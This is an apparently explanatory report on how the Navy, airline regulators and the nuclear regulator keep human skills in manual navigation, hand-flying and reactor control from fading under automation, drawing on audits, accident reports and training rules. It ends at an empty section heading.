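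Navy rules still required a log of the ship's true position. A quartermaster filled it in from a screen in the chart room, with instructions to read only the coordinates and keep the map out of view. The Navy says nobody shared these positions with the navigation team or the bridge. Quartermasters also kept one of the two paper plots, so the test depended partly on their separating the two jobs.

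The captain, Kelly Fletcher, took a personal risk by approving the plan. The *Essex* is 847 feet long and had to carry about 3,000 people home. Stanton said Fletcher would have taken the blame if the navigation had failed, and she thought most captains would have refused.

#### The crossing

The ship ended the first day five nautical miles off its track, the furthest it strayed. O'Donnell and Chlaupek say it stayed within two miles for the rest of the voyage and within one by the time it reached San Diego. The Navy's account gives an average of two miles for the whole crossing. The accounts also differ on whether the crossing took five days or six, perhaps because they count partial days differently.

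The crew found waiting between fixes harder than taking them. They routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and cloud twice extended the gap beyond 15 hours. After each fix, they compared the ship's position with where it should have been, estimated how far wind and current had pushed it, and chose a new course to compensate. They couldn't tell whether they were right until the next fix, usually about 12 hours later. A steering error of one degree at 16 knots would put the ship nearly 3.5 miles off track in that time.

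The voyage was also a lot of work for Stanton and O'Donnell, who spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, including three to four hours of calculation. They suggest that other ships use STELLA for the arithmetic, which would be easier but would leave the crew dependent on a computer.

#### What the voyages have in common

*Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* (Fairbanks, 2020) describes a similar trip that the minesweeper made off Japan in 2020. Its crew did use STELLA, and a second team monitored the ship's position on GPS. The navigator said his school had given students sextant measurements to type into the program, but at sea he had to take them himself, sometimes through cloud.

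| Ship | Distance (miles) | Calculations | Outside help | Furthest off track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benfold*, 2016 | 1,341 | Pocket calculator and books | Four merchant marine cadets | 4 miles |
| *Patriot*, 2020 | 1,100 | STELLA | A chief quartermaster from the squadron | Not reported |
| *Essex*, 2022 | Over 1,800 | By hand | The Navy's lead navigation instructor | 5 miles |

All three ships brought in someone from outside who knew the subject, and all three had captains who wanted to try it. The destroyer USS *Porter* crossed the Atlantic in a similar way in 2023, after its navigator and senior quartermaster asked to. The voyages show that a willing crew can regain the skill with good teaching, but they are a poor guide to what an average ship could do if it lost GPS with only its own crew aboard. O'Donnell said that the *Essex* had proved the Navy had at least one navigator who could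 work without electronics, and that he would bet there were a few more.

### Orders to practise

Since 2015 the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a "day's work" in celestial navigation, a set routine of sights and calculations, each day. But when O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on his courses for navigators and assistant navigators whether they had ever done one, fewer than half said they had. Most admitted that celestial navigation was the first thing they gave up when administrative work piled up.

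This was one instructor's informal count, and some students may have had little chance to do a day's work before the course. Even so, most prospective navigators had never done this daily task, so it clearly wasn't being done every day. The Coast Guard seems to have had the same trouble. Its largest ships must "maintain proficiency in the art of celestial navigation", but according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, most of their sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers.

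The Navy has been firmer about other bridge skills. Under rules announced in the Navy's *CNSF Signs New Surface Warfare Watchstander Proficiency Requirements Instruction* (2018), an officer of the deck, who runs the bridge during a watch, must stand at least one watch every 45 days, and an engineering officer of the watch must stand one every 30 days. Anyone who exceeds the limit needs a refresher. The rules count watches rather than testing performance, but they at least attach a consequence to missed practice. They do not cover the navigator, and an officer can meet them without using a sextant.

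By 2026 the Navy had lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven. Students learned paper charts and sextants before they moved on to electronic systems. O'Donnell, who supervises the course, told the U.S. Department of War that this order helps officers to look at a screen and say "that doesn't look right". The training is therefore meant to help officers notice errors in electronic systems as well as take over from those systems.

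The surface commander's order to practise on open-ocean crossings requires less practice than the daily rule, and it may be easier to enforce because it is clear when a ship is crossing an ocean. The Department of War does not report how many ships comply, or how accurately their crews can fix a position.

It does report a 17 per cent rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students, which the course's lead instructor credits to the longer curriculum. That is encouraging, but these rates only measure performance by the end of the course, so they don't show whether students can still take a star sight a year later, after months of relying on GPS.

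O'Donnell and Chlaupek propose that navigators submit the previous day's celestial checklist with the noon report to the captain. This would reveal skipped practice, but a completed checklist only records that the crew practiced. The Navy could easily measure the skill itself. Whenever a crew takes a sextant fix with GPS running, the distance between the two positions shows how accurate the fix was. Collecting these distances across the fleet would show which crews could manage without GPS.

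### A second machine instead of a person

The Navy could instead back up GPS with another machine. Warships already carry inertial navigation systems, which need no outside signal. But small measurement errors build up, so the systems need an occasional fix from another source.

Radio beacons used to provide such a source. But the United States shut down its two long-range networks, Omega and later Loran, after GPS made them seem unnecessary, and skills can disappear for the same reason.

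Automating celestial navigation is an old idea. Kaplan argued in 1999, according to Garvin, that the method's main weaknesses come from the human observer. Positions are accurate only to a few miles and come only a few times a day because a busy person has to take each sight by eye and calculate the position. A camera and a computer could do much better. Aircraft such as the SR-71 spy plane carried automatic star trackers in the twentieth century, and an American defence official has said that an automated system could fix a position to within 50 metres, according to Inside GNSS's *The Stars Return*.

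Ships may soon have them too. The French company Sodern says its new star tracker for ships can work in daylight and find a position to within a few hundred metres. Daily Euronaval's *Astradia* (2026) reports that sea trials will begin in 2027, with production possible from 2028.

Other systems navigate without using the sky. MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* (October 2026) described software that matches radar images of the coast to a stored map. That helps near land, where a ship is most likely to hit something, but not in mid-ocean. Cazalet (2026), in *Navigation via space junk, magnetic fields, and gravity*, covers still newer ideas from Honeywell Aerospace, such as magnetic navigation, which compares the local magnetic field with a map of how it varies from place to place.

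A working machine easily beats a person on accuracy and effort. The *Essex* needed two experts for 18 hours a day, and their results were still worse than a star tracker should achieve by itself. Cloud can block the view for both a sextant and an automatic star tracker, and John Kemp recalls in *Astro Navigation Remembered* (2012) that the sky could stay overcast all the way from New York to Liverpool. An inertial system can keep working under cloud.

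But most of these machines are not yet on ships. In October 2026, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned that interference with satellite navigation was increasing and that many alternatives were unlikely to be available at scale soon. It therefore urged mariners to keep up navigation practices that do not depend on satellites, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

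Once good alternatives arrive, there will be fewer reasons to keep the sextant. It would still work after a power failure or an attack on the ship's computers, either of which could disable both GPS and its electronic backup. It could also help a navigator decide which is right when GPS and the inertial system disagree by many miles.

If the Navy had reliable star trackers, it might reasonably train one or two people on each ship to a high standard instead of asking every junior officer to learn the full method. They would need more practice and closer testing than the fleet gets now, because nobody else aboard could cover for them.

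## Have regulators' appeals to fly by hand worked?

Navy rules required navigators to take star sights every day, even if many did not. By contrast, aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have not set a minimum amount of hand-flying for airlines' ordinary passenger and cargo flights. Since 2013 they have encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. The United States has also made some hand-flown exercises compulsory, but only in a simulator.

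There is little evidence that regulators' appeals have changed what pilots do. In 2025 Europe's regulator reported that some airlines still required full automation at all times except during take-off and landing.

### What counts as manual flying

On an airliner the autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight director only shows the pilot which way to steer.

Pilots can use these systems in different combinations, so "manual" flying can involve very different amounts of work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, defines it broadly in *Flightpath Management* (2022) as any flying in which pilots physically control the aircraft's pitch, roll, yaw or thrust. That definition covers every row of this table except the first.

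| Autopilot | Autothrottle | Flight director | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Programs the route or selects headings, speeds and altitudes, then monitors |
| On | Off | On | Sets engine power while the autopilot steers |
| Off | On | On | Steers by following the flight director |
| Off | Off | On | Follows the flight director and sets engine power |
| Off | On | Off | Works out how to steer from the basic instruments |
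| Off | Off | Off | Works out how to steer and sets engine power |

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General uses the term "full manual" only for the last row. If flying with the flight director also counts as manual, an airline could truthfully report plenty of manual flying by pilots who never turned the flight director off. That matters because Casner's pilots made far more errors during a missed approach on raw data than with the flight director.

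The FAA recommends that pilots practise all five manual settings. But its list does not include switching off the moving map or the flight management computer, so a pilot could practise all five without having to work out where the aircraft is. Casner's pilots had the most trouble with that kind of task. Elsewhere in the same document, the FAA recognises that manual flying can also mean flying without those aids.

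### Two crashes

Two crashes did much to raise concern about hand-flying, although neither was simply a failure to steer.

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

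France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the pilot's control inputs had destabilised the aircraft. The crew then failed to recognise the stall, so they never took the actions that could have ended it. The BEA also cited a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude. Poor control skill therefore helped cause the emergency, but the failure to diagnose the stall made it fatal, because lowering the nose takes little dexterity once a pilot knows it is necessary.

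In July 2013 Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, flew too low and too slowly on its approach to San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, gave four elements of the probable cause:

- The crew mismanaged the descent.
- The pilot flying switched off automatic speed control without meaning to.
- The crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately.
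- They delayed abandoning the landing after they realised that the aircraft was too low and too slow.

Managing a descent by eye takes control skill, and the Asiana crew did it badly. But the pilot also misunderstood what the automation was doing, and nobody watched the airspeed closely enough to catch the mistake in time. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had inadequately described the autothrottle and related systems. It also recommended that Asiana give its pilots more manual flying in training and in line operations.

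Poor monitoring has a long history in airline accidents. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 major American airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The share among all accidents is probably lower.

More practice flying by hand might have helped both the Air France and the Asiana crews, but they also needed to be better at recognising what their aircraft was doing.

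### The first alert and the training rule

Six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). The alert reported that a recent analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, but did not give the size of the increase.

The FAA encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in training and line operations. It suggested that pilots practise when their workload was low and in airspace where they did not need the autopilot, which mostly means below 29,000 feet. Above that height, aircraft may be separated vertically by as little as 1,000 feet, and airlines require the autopilot to hold their altitude. The FAA also warned that pilots on long flights with relief crews may get few chances to practise.

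These were recommendations, so airlines could decline to follow them. The FAA set no deadline and did not ask airlines to report what they had done.

In November 2013 the FAA followed the alert with a binding rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (Federal Register, 2013). Airlines had more than five years to comply, until 12 March 2019, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's Senate testimony, *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System* (Scovel, 2019).

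The rule requires pilots to practise the following in a full-scope simulator:

- flying by hand at speeds just above the stall warning
- flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading
- flying a departure and an arrival by hand on instruments
- recovering from an upset, a condition in which the crew may lose control of the aircraft
- recovering from a stall
- recovering from a bounced landing.

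The regulation, in eCFR's *Pilots*, requires each airline to include these exercises in a training program approved by the FAA, which also approves the simulators. Pilots must do the exercises when they first train, when they change aircraft type or become captains, and in recurrent training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The rule added two hours to initial ground training and half an hour to recurrent ground training. Examiners test pilots on the hand-flown departure and arrival, so the FAA has evidence of how well pilots do that exercise, as well as whether they did it.

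Airlines must follow the rule, which covers the unreliable airspeed and subsequent stall that the crew of Air France 447 faced. But it applies only to training. On regular flights, pilots may still switch on the autopilot at 500 feet after take-off, or lower if the FAA has approved it.

### What auditors found at nine airlines

Two members of Congress asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine how well the FAA oversaw training in cockpit automation. The auditors drew nine airlines at random from 81, interviewed their managers, and spoke to pilots at eight of them. They finished in November 2015, nearly three years after the first alert.

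The DOT Office of Inspector General found that two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. Only two analysed data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the nine specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying in their initial simulator training. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring.

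One of the airlines that discouraged hand-flying told its pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. That exception resembled the FAA's advice to practise when workload was low. But the airline's senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy left them almost no opportunity to practise.

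The sample was too small to show how common such policies were. If two of nine randomly chosen airlines discourage hand-flying, the share among all 81 could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.

The finding about the FAA does not depend on the sample size. The agency had not determined whether airlines had increased opportunities for manual flying since its alert, and it had not told its inspectors how to judge whether pilots were getting enough practice. Neither the FAA nor the airlines tracked which training exercises pilots flew by hand and which they flew with automation.

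Training policies also differed. One airline emphasised hand-flying for first officers, who usually have less experience than captains, while another encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. Airbus had announced a training plan for its new A350 that began with a simulator session flown by hand, which gave pilots a chance to learn how the aircraft handles before they were introduced to its automation.

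### What happened to the recommendations

The auditors recommended that the FAA define ways to measure how well pilots monitor, and develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to keep up their manual skills.

The FAA accepted the recommendation on manual skills and replied that its 2013 rule already met it. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. On monitoring, the FAA agreed to write guidance on pilots' duties but would not base training on measurements. The auditors left both recommendations open.

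Congress then stepped in. In July 2016, in the U.S. Congress' *FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016* (2016), it gave the FAA 180 days to do four things:

- set up a process to verify that airlines train pilots to monitor automation and to fly without it
- develop measures of monitoring skill, which the FAA had resisted
- tell inspectors how to track and assess pilots' proficiency in manual flight
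- explain to airlines and inspectors how to comply with the 2013 rule.

This demand was stronger than the auditors' because it covered verification and what inspectors should do. It still did not require any pilot to fly by hand in line operations.

The auditors closed the recommendation on manual flying on 27 April 2017 and the one on monitoring on 28 June, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Recommendation Dashboard*, which does not give their reasons. Closing a recommendation normally means that the auditors have accepted the agency's response, not that they have found an improvement in pilots' skills. In his 2019 testimony, Scovel credited the FAA with "steps to emphasize the importance" of manual flying and monitoring, but he did not report any change in how much pilots flew by hand or how well they did it.

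### More detailed advice

A week after the auditors closed the recommendation on manual flying, the FAA issued a second, much more specific alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The FAA said airlines should "permit and encourage" hand-flying, and pilots should at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, or even the entire flight. Airlines should also assess manual flying in all their training courses. The captain should decide when to practise, after considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day, the crew's experience and the aircraft's condition.

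The alert drew on *Recommendation 16-9*, a 2016 proposal from ACT ARC, a committee of airline training specialists that advises the FAA. The committee wanted pilots to practise hand flying beyond the first 1,000 feet of the departure and the last 1,000 feet of the approach. It also wanted airlines to formally assess the risks of practising on line flights, but the FAA left this recommendation out of the alert.

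The committee advised against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. It knew of no evidence for any particular target and said the question should be reopened if some appeared. The FAA repeated the advice against quotas in 2017 and 2022.

A quota of hand-flying hours might lead a pilot who is short at the end of the month to practise in bad weather, and it would not distinguish between following a flight director and flying on raw data. But without a minimum, neither an airline nor an inspector can say when a pilot has practised too little. The lack of evidence is also partly due to a lack of measurement. If most airlines do not record how much their pilots fly by hand, researchers cannot easily find out how much is enough.

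The 2022 advisory circular, AC 120-123, is the FAA's fullest treatment of the subject. In it, the FAA asks airlines to make every pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually. It advises airlines to give pilots on long flights with relief crews specific opportunities to fly by hand, and to explain how pilots should regain their skills after an absence. It also adopts the committee's idea of a formal risk assessment.

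In the circular, the FAA acknowledges that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand in existing tests are familiar and repetitive, so they may not reveal a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests less predictable tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control.

The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the binding training rules, so the FAA can refer to it when approving a training program. The circular itself is not legally binding, and an airline may propose another way. For line operations, the FAA mostly relies on airlines to check themselves, using test results, pilot surveys and recorded flight data.

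### Europe's more cautious advice

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its own advice on manual flying in April 2013 and revised it in June 2025. The revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), is still not mandatory. EASA judged that the problem did not justify a safety directive, which would have bound airlines.

Twelve years after the first bulletin, EASA's earlier advice had not produced a common approach among European airlines. Some required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA did not report how many airlines fell into each group, or whether the proportions had changed since 2013.

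EASA encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights. It cites the FAA's circular as useful guidance but disagrees with its suggestion that pilots might fly extensively by hand on normal flights. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully the conditions under which pilots may do so. It also asks airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual practice makes flying less precise, and to adjust their policies if it does.

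Requirements for the use of cockpit automation also vary between countries, according to a survey of aviation authorities in the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2022 audit, *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training*. The auditors also found that the FAA's training guidance for particular aircraft did not clearly state how much experience it assumed pilots would have, which matters because newer pilots may need more than a refresher.

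### Should pilots practise with passengers on board?

The case for caution is that automation flies precisely and reduces the crew's workload, which leaves both pilots more attention for monitoring. A pilot who turns it off for practice gives up some of that benefit on a flight that did not need hand-flying. In a simulator, a mistake harms nobody, and an instructor can stop the exercise, explain what went wrong and let the pilot try again. The FAA's advisory committee similarly recommended practice where an instructor's input "can have maximum effect". Some exercises, such as recovering from a full stall, do not belong on a passenger flight.

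But simulator sessions are infrequent, and required exercises take up much of each one. The simulator also may not match the aircraft. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, Scovel told the Senate that no American airline had a simulator for the MAX, and that existing simulators did not fully reproduce it.

Pilots may also avoid hand-flying during graded simulator sessions. One FAA-authorised examiner told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. This is one examiner's account, but the incentive is clear. The 2013 rule partly addresses the problem by requiring a hand-flown departure and arrival.

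Line flights offer much more frequent practice than simulator sessions, with real traffic, weather and radio calls. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicts precise flying, which supports using line flights for practice, although Casner's smaller study found no link between practice and performance. Neither study compared practice on line flights with the same amount of practice in a simulator.

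The two regulators' advice is more similar than its tone suggests. Both want airlines to consider weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience, and both accept that the autopilot is sometimes the right choice. An arrival in clear weather and light traffic, with a rested crew and a second pilot watching, seems a reasonable time to practise. It is harder to keep a sensible list of conditions from ruling out nearly all manual flying, as happened at the airline whose pilots almost never met a "low-threat" environment. Airlines could avoid this by naming specific routes, airports or phases of flight where they expect pilots to practise, then checking whether they do.

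Better figures would help settle the disagreement. EASA's bulletin does not show how often hand-flying practice leads to trouble on line flights, and the FAA's two alerts do not show how many handling errors it prevents.

### Has anything changed since 2013?

Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automation 90 per cent of the time. This is the most quoted figure, but the officials told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis had confirmed it. Scovel repeated the estimate in 2019, so it cannot show whether pilots' habits had changed since it was first made.

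The FAA wrote in its 2022 circular that pilots, on average, fly manually for only a small part of the flight, "usually only during takeoff and landing". It attributed this to operational data but gave no percentage or trend with the statement. The description is still discouraging, coming nine years after the FAA first asked airlines to promote hand-flying.

The advice may still have had some effect, because opportunities for hand-flying were shrinking. By the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automated systems to follow precise routes. Seven of the ten busiest American airports significantly increased their use of such arrival routes between 2010 and 2013. If pilots flew by hand as much after the alerts as before, the advice might have prevented a decline. Testing this would require figures on hand-flying from before and after 2013.

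The FAA reported an increase in handling errors in its 2013 alert, and in 2022 it described declining manual skills as a "potential vulnerability" in accident and incident data. These statements do not use a common measure, so they also cannot show whether errors became more or less frequent.

Fatal accidents on American airlines were too rare to show whether pilots had become better or worse at flying by hand. When an engine failure killed a passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight in April 2018, it was the first passenger death on an American airline in more than nine years, according to Scovel. That record is a strong argument that highly automated flying is safe.

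Recorded flight data would be more useful. Airlines could measure how long pilots fly with the autopilot and flight director off, and how far they stray from their intended speed and path. Because policies vary across Europe, researchers could also compare pilots from airlines that encourage hand-flying with pilots from airlines that restrict it, giving both groups the same unexpected raw-data approach in a simulator. If they accounted for differences in routes, aircraft and experience, they could test whether an airline's policy affects its pilots' skill.

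## How do nuclear operators stay practised in manual control?

Federal rules govern American reactor operators' retraining, tests and time on shift. Nuclear plants therefore have much less freedom than airlines, which can largely decide how often their pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

Regulators made retraining compulsory in 1973, but it took a serious accident and about two more decades before the system worked as intended. There is now good evidence that operators pass their tests, but much less evidence that the training helps them in a real emergency.

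### Who does what in a control room

A reactor operator holds a licence to work the controls. According to the eCFR, American regulations define controls narrowly as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. A senior operator can also work the controls and directs the other operators. Auxiliary operators open valves and start pumps elsewhere in the plant, and need no licence.

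At steady power, much of the plant runs automatically. Automatic controllers hold pressures, temperatures and water levels at their set values. If a measurement crosses a safety limit, the protection system acts without operator input. It trips the reactor, which means inserting the control rods to stop the chain reaction, and starts emergency cooling if needed.

Startups and shutdowns involve far more manual work. Operators follow written procedures, keeping track of their place, and adjust many of the controls themselves. They also follow written procedures after a reactor trip, to check that the automatic systems have worked and to keep the plant stable.

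Operators can control reactivity by moving the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, they can also change the amount of boron dissolved in the cooling water. Boron absorbs neutrons too, so adding it lowers the power and diluting it raises it, though the effect takes several minutes. In a boiling-water reactor, operators can speed up the flow of water through the core, which sweeps away steam bubbles and raises the power.

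A pilot could practise hand-flying on most flights by switching off the autopilot, but a reactor may run for 18 months or more without a planned shutdown, so an operator may have no startup to practise on.

### Controlling feedwater by hand during a startup

A pressurised-water reactor heats water kept liquid by high pressure. This water passes through thousands of tubes inside the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Feedwater replaces what boils away. The protection system trips the reactor if the water level in a steam generator drops too low. If the level rises too high, water could reach the turbine, so the system stops the turbine and cuts off the main feedwater.

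At high power, an automatic controller manages the level, partly by comparing the steam leaving with the feedwater entering. At low power the flows are too small to measure reliably, so at many plants, especially older ones, an operator controls the feedwater by hand through a small bypass valve. The details vary, but a startup exercise runs roughly like this:

1. The reactor operator withdraws the control rods in small steps until the chain reaction sustains itself, then raises the power until it noticeably warms the water.
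2. The reactor operator keeps the power steady at a few per cent, while a second operator holds the steam generator levels with the bypass valves.
3. The crew draws more steam. Pressure in the steam generators falls, more bubbles form, and the bubbles push the water level up, even though the steam generators are losing water. The second operator must not respond by cutting the feedwater.
4. The second operator opens a bypass valve slightly. The incoming water is relatively cold and collapses some of the bubbles, so the level falls before it rises. The operator waits to see the real trend before making another change.
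5. At roughly 15 to 25 per cent of full power, the crew moves the flow from the bypass valves to the main valves. Once the levels are steady, they switch on the automatic controller.

Operators call these misleading movements "shrink and swell". An inexperienced operator who sees the level fall in step 4 may open the valve further and have far too much water a few minutes later. Bainbridge described the same kind of overshooting in operators who were out of practice. The extra cold water also cools the water returning to the reactor. This usually raises reactivity, which makes the reactor operator's job harder too.

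In the exercise, operators practise a control skill, judging the size and timing of each adjustment, and a cognitive skill, keeping track of how much water is really there. On a simulator, an instructor can add a stuck valve or a false level reading. Some plants now have digital controllers that manage feedwater at low power as well, so controlling it by hand has become purely a fallback skill there.

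### Why retraining became compulsory

Congress has required reactor operators to hold licences since 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power, had not wanted to license them. Its chairman argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own staff, according to *Operator Licensing History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC in 1975. A senator replied that someone "pulling the wrong lever" was also the public's concern. The AEC modelled its first rules, in 1955, on the government's licensing of pilots. It tested applicants' competence and health and left the rest to their employers.

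Operators renewed their licences every two years by showing that they had worked safely and competently, with no further exam. That was reasonable while plants started and stopped often. In any two-year period, about 98 per cent of operators had a chance to observe and take part in startups, shutdowns and sudden changes in the plant's condition.

In the late 1960s, AEC staff realised that this would change because newer, larger plants would run for much longer without interruption, giving operators fewer chances to practise startups and shutdowns or deal with emergencies. The staff proposed retraining to replace the experience operators would no longer get on the job. Under the rules that took effect in September 1973, plants had to offer a requalification program, and operators had to complete it or pass another exam to renew their licences. The AEC had acted before the skill faded, whereas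 the US Navy restored celestial navigation only after new officers had gone years without learning it.

The early program required as few as ten reactivity changes over the term of a licence, according to *Rulemaking Plan for Changes to 10 CFR Part 55*, a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations (Travers, 1999). In 1975 Forrest Remick, a university administrator who had worked as an operator, trainer and examiner, complained that training relied too much on rote memory and aimed at passing exams instead of understanding reactors.

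### Three Mile Island and its aftermath

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators misread the signs and reduced its flow to a trickle. Several hours passed before anyone recognised the problem and flooded the core with water, and by then the reactor was beyond repair.

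A presidential commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and the NRC's training standards "shallow". The operators knew how to work the valves and pumps, but they could not recognise a leak or judge whether to override a system that was working correctly. Retraining had been compulsory for more than five years when the accident happened, so requiring it had not been enough.

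The NRC raised the pass mark on written exams for new operators from 70 to 80 per cent, with at least 70 per cent in each section. It required two senior operators on each shift instead of one, and added a shift technical adviser with an engineering or science degree, or equivalent, and special training in accidents. It also told plants to use simulators more.

Enforcement lagged behind. In 1983 the NRC's internal auditors reported that the agency had given no requalification exams and had approved licence renewals automatically to avoid a backlog. Senior staff conceded that there were problems but said the auditors had overstated them. Congress had told the NRC in 1982 to issue regulations or guidance on training within 12 months, but the NRC did not issue its final rule on operators' licences until March 1987.

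Part of the delay came from a dispute with the industry, which had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and was spending heavily on its own system for accrediting training. Industry leaders argued that binding rules would encourage plants to meet the minimum instead of aiming higher. The NRC largely agreed, and in 1985 it issued a policy statement endorsing INPO's program instead of writing its own training rules. By early 1986, INPO had accredited 131 training programs at 31 sites, but 610 programs still lacked accreditation.

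The advocacy group Public Citizen sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had ordered the NRC to set requirements and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The NRC approved a binding training rule in 1993, written so as not to disturb INPO's accreditation.

This history helps explain why retraining became established in nuclear power while hand-flying on airline flights was still only recommended. The nuclear regulator also preferred guidance for a time, but Congress had demanded requirements, and someone outside the agency was willing to go to court over it.

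### What the rules require today

The current requalification rule, section 55.59 of eCFR's *Licenses*, lists 27 control manipulations and plant events. Operators must practise 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, where they apply to the plant's design. The table gives the main ones.

| How often | Manual control in normal operation | Failures and accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Startup; shutdown; control of feedwater or steam generators by hand during both; adding or diluting boron at power; power changes of 10 per cent or more by hand | Loss of reactor coolant, from small leaks to large ones; loss of coolant flow; loss of feedwater; loss of electrical power |
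| Every two years | None | Stuck or misplaced control rods; failure of an automatic system that affects reactivity; failure of a nuclear instrument; reactor trip; break in a main steam line |

Operators can use a simulator to practise any task they do not perform at the plant. These tasks include routine reactor operation as well as responding to automation failures, so the practice covers more than taking over after an obvious breakdown.

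The rule is flexible in two ways. A senior operator gets credit for directing a manipulation that someone else performs. The NRC can also approve a program based on a "systems approach to training" in place of the list, so not every plant has to follow the list line by line. Under that approach, a plant analyses each job, sets learning objectives, tests whether trainees meet them, and revises the training according to how people perform at work.

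#### Time on shift

To keep an active licence, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls. These shifts may involve little manual control, but they keep operators familiar with the plant's current condition, which Bainbridge considered essential for good decisions.

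#### Tests and failures

Operators take a written exam every two years on a sample of what they should know, and an operating test every year to show what they can do. Plants write and grade both. If an operator fails, the NRC may require evidence that they have successfully completed more training before they return to licensed duties. Licences last six years, and operators cannot renew them without passing the required tests.

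The NRC supervises operator requalification through inspections, which it describes in *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). At most sites, inspectors watch operators in the real control room four times a year and in training or exams another four times. Every two years, at least two examiners or inspectors review the whole program, usually during a week on site. They check the quality of the exams, whether the plant's assessors catch operators' mistakes, and whether the simulator behaves like the plant.

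If half or more of the people taking a requalification exam fail, the NRC may start a wider inspection of the plant's training. The NRC can also give the exams itself if it loses confidence in the plant's ability to run them.

#### The cost in time

American reactor operators typically spend about one week in six in training, because of how plants organise their crews rather than because regulations require it. Plants repeat the same training for a different crew each week, so with six crews each operator trains for eight or nine weeks a year. That leaves five crews to run the plant at any time, so it needs about a fifth more operators than it would without the training. Some of the training time goes on classroom work and exams rather than practice at the controls.

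### Simulators in place of the real plant

Before 1987, the NRC did not consider simulator experience necessarily equivalent to experience at a plant. Few simulators reproduced a particular control room, and their computer models were limited. A 1987 rule required every operating test to include a simulator session and a walk through the plant. Every licensed plant eventually acquired a simulator modelled on a specific reactor, according to the Federal Register. Simulator training has since become standard practice worldwide, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports in *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators*.

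Under the 1987 rule, trainees at an operating plant still had to make five significant changes to reactivity or power on the reactor itself before applying for a first licence. Some plants struggled to find enough opportunities. Travers reported that plants restarting after a long shutdown had to keep pausing so that trainees could take turns at the controls.

In 2001 the NRC allowed trainees to make all five changes on a simulator instead. The simulator must reproduce the reactor's most recent load of fuel, and trainees must complete each exercise without departing from the procedures or the approved scenario. The new rule affected licence applicants, while operators in requalification could already do much of their practice on simulators.

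The teaching case for the change is strong. A simulator lets trainees practise a wider range of tasks and leaves more time for individual instruction, without disturbing a working reactor. But Travers also warned that a typical simulator could combine current features of the plant with some that engineers had already replaced or only planned. The five power changes on the real reactor had shown trainees exactly how their own plant responded. New operators still get on-the-job training, but they can now qualify without ever making a significant power change on a real reactor.

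### Do operators perform better as a result?

#### Test results

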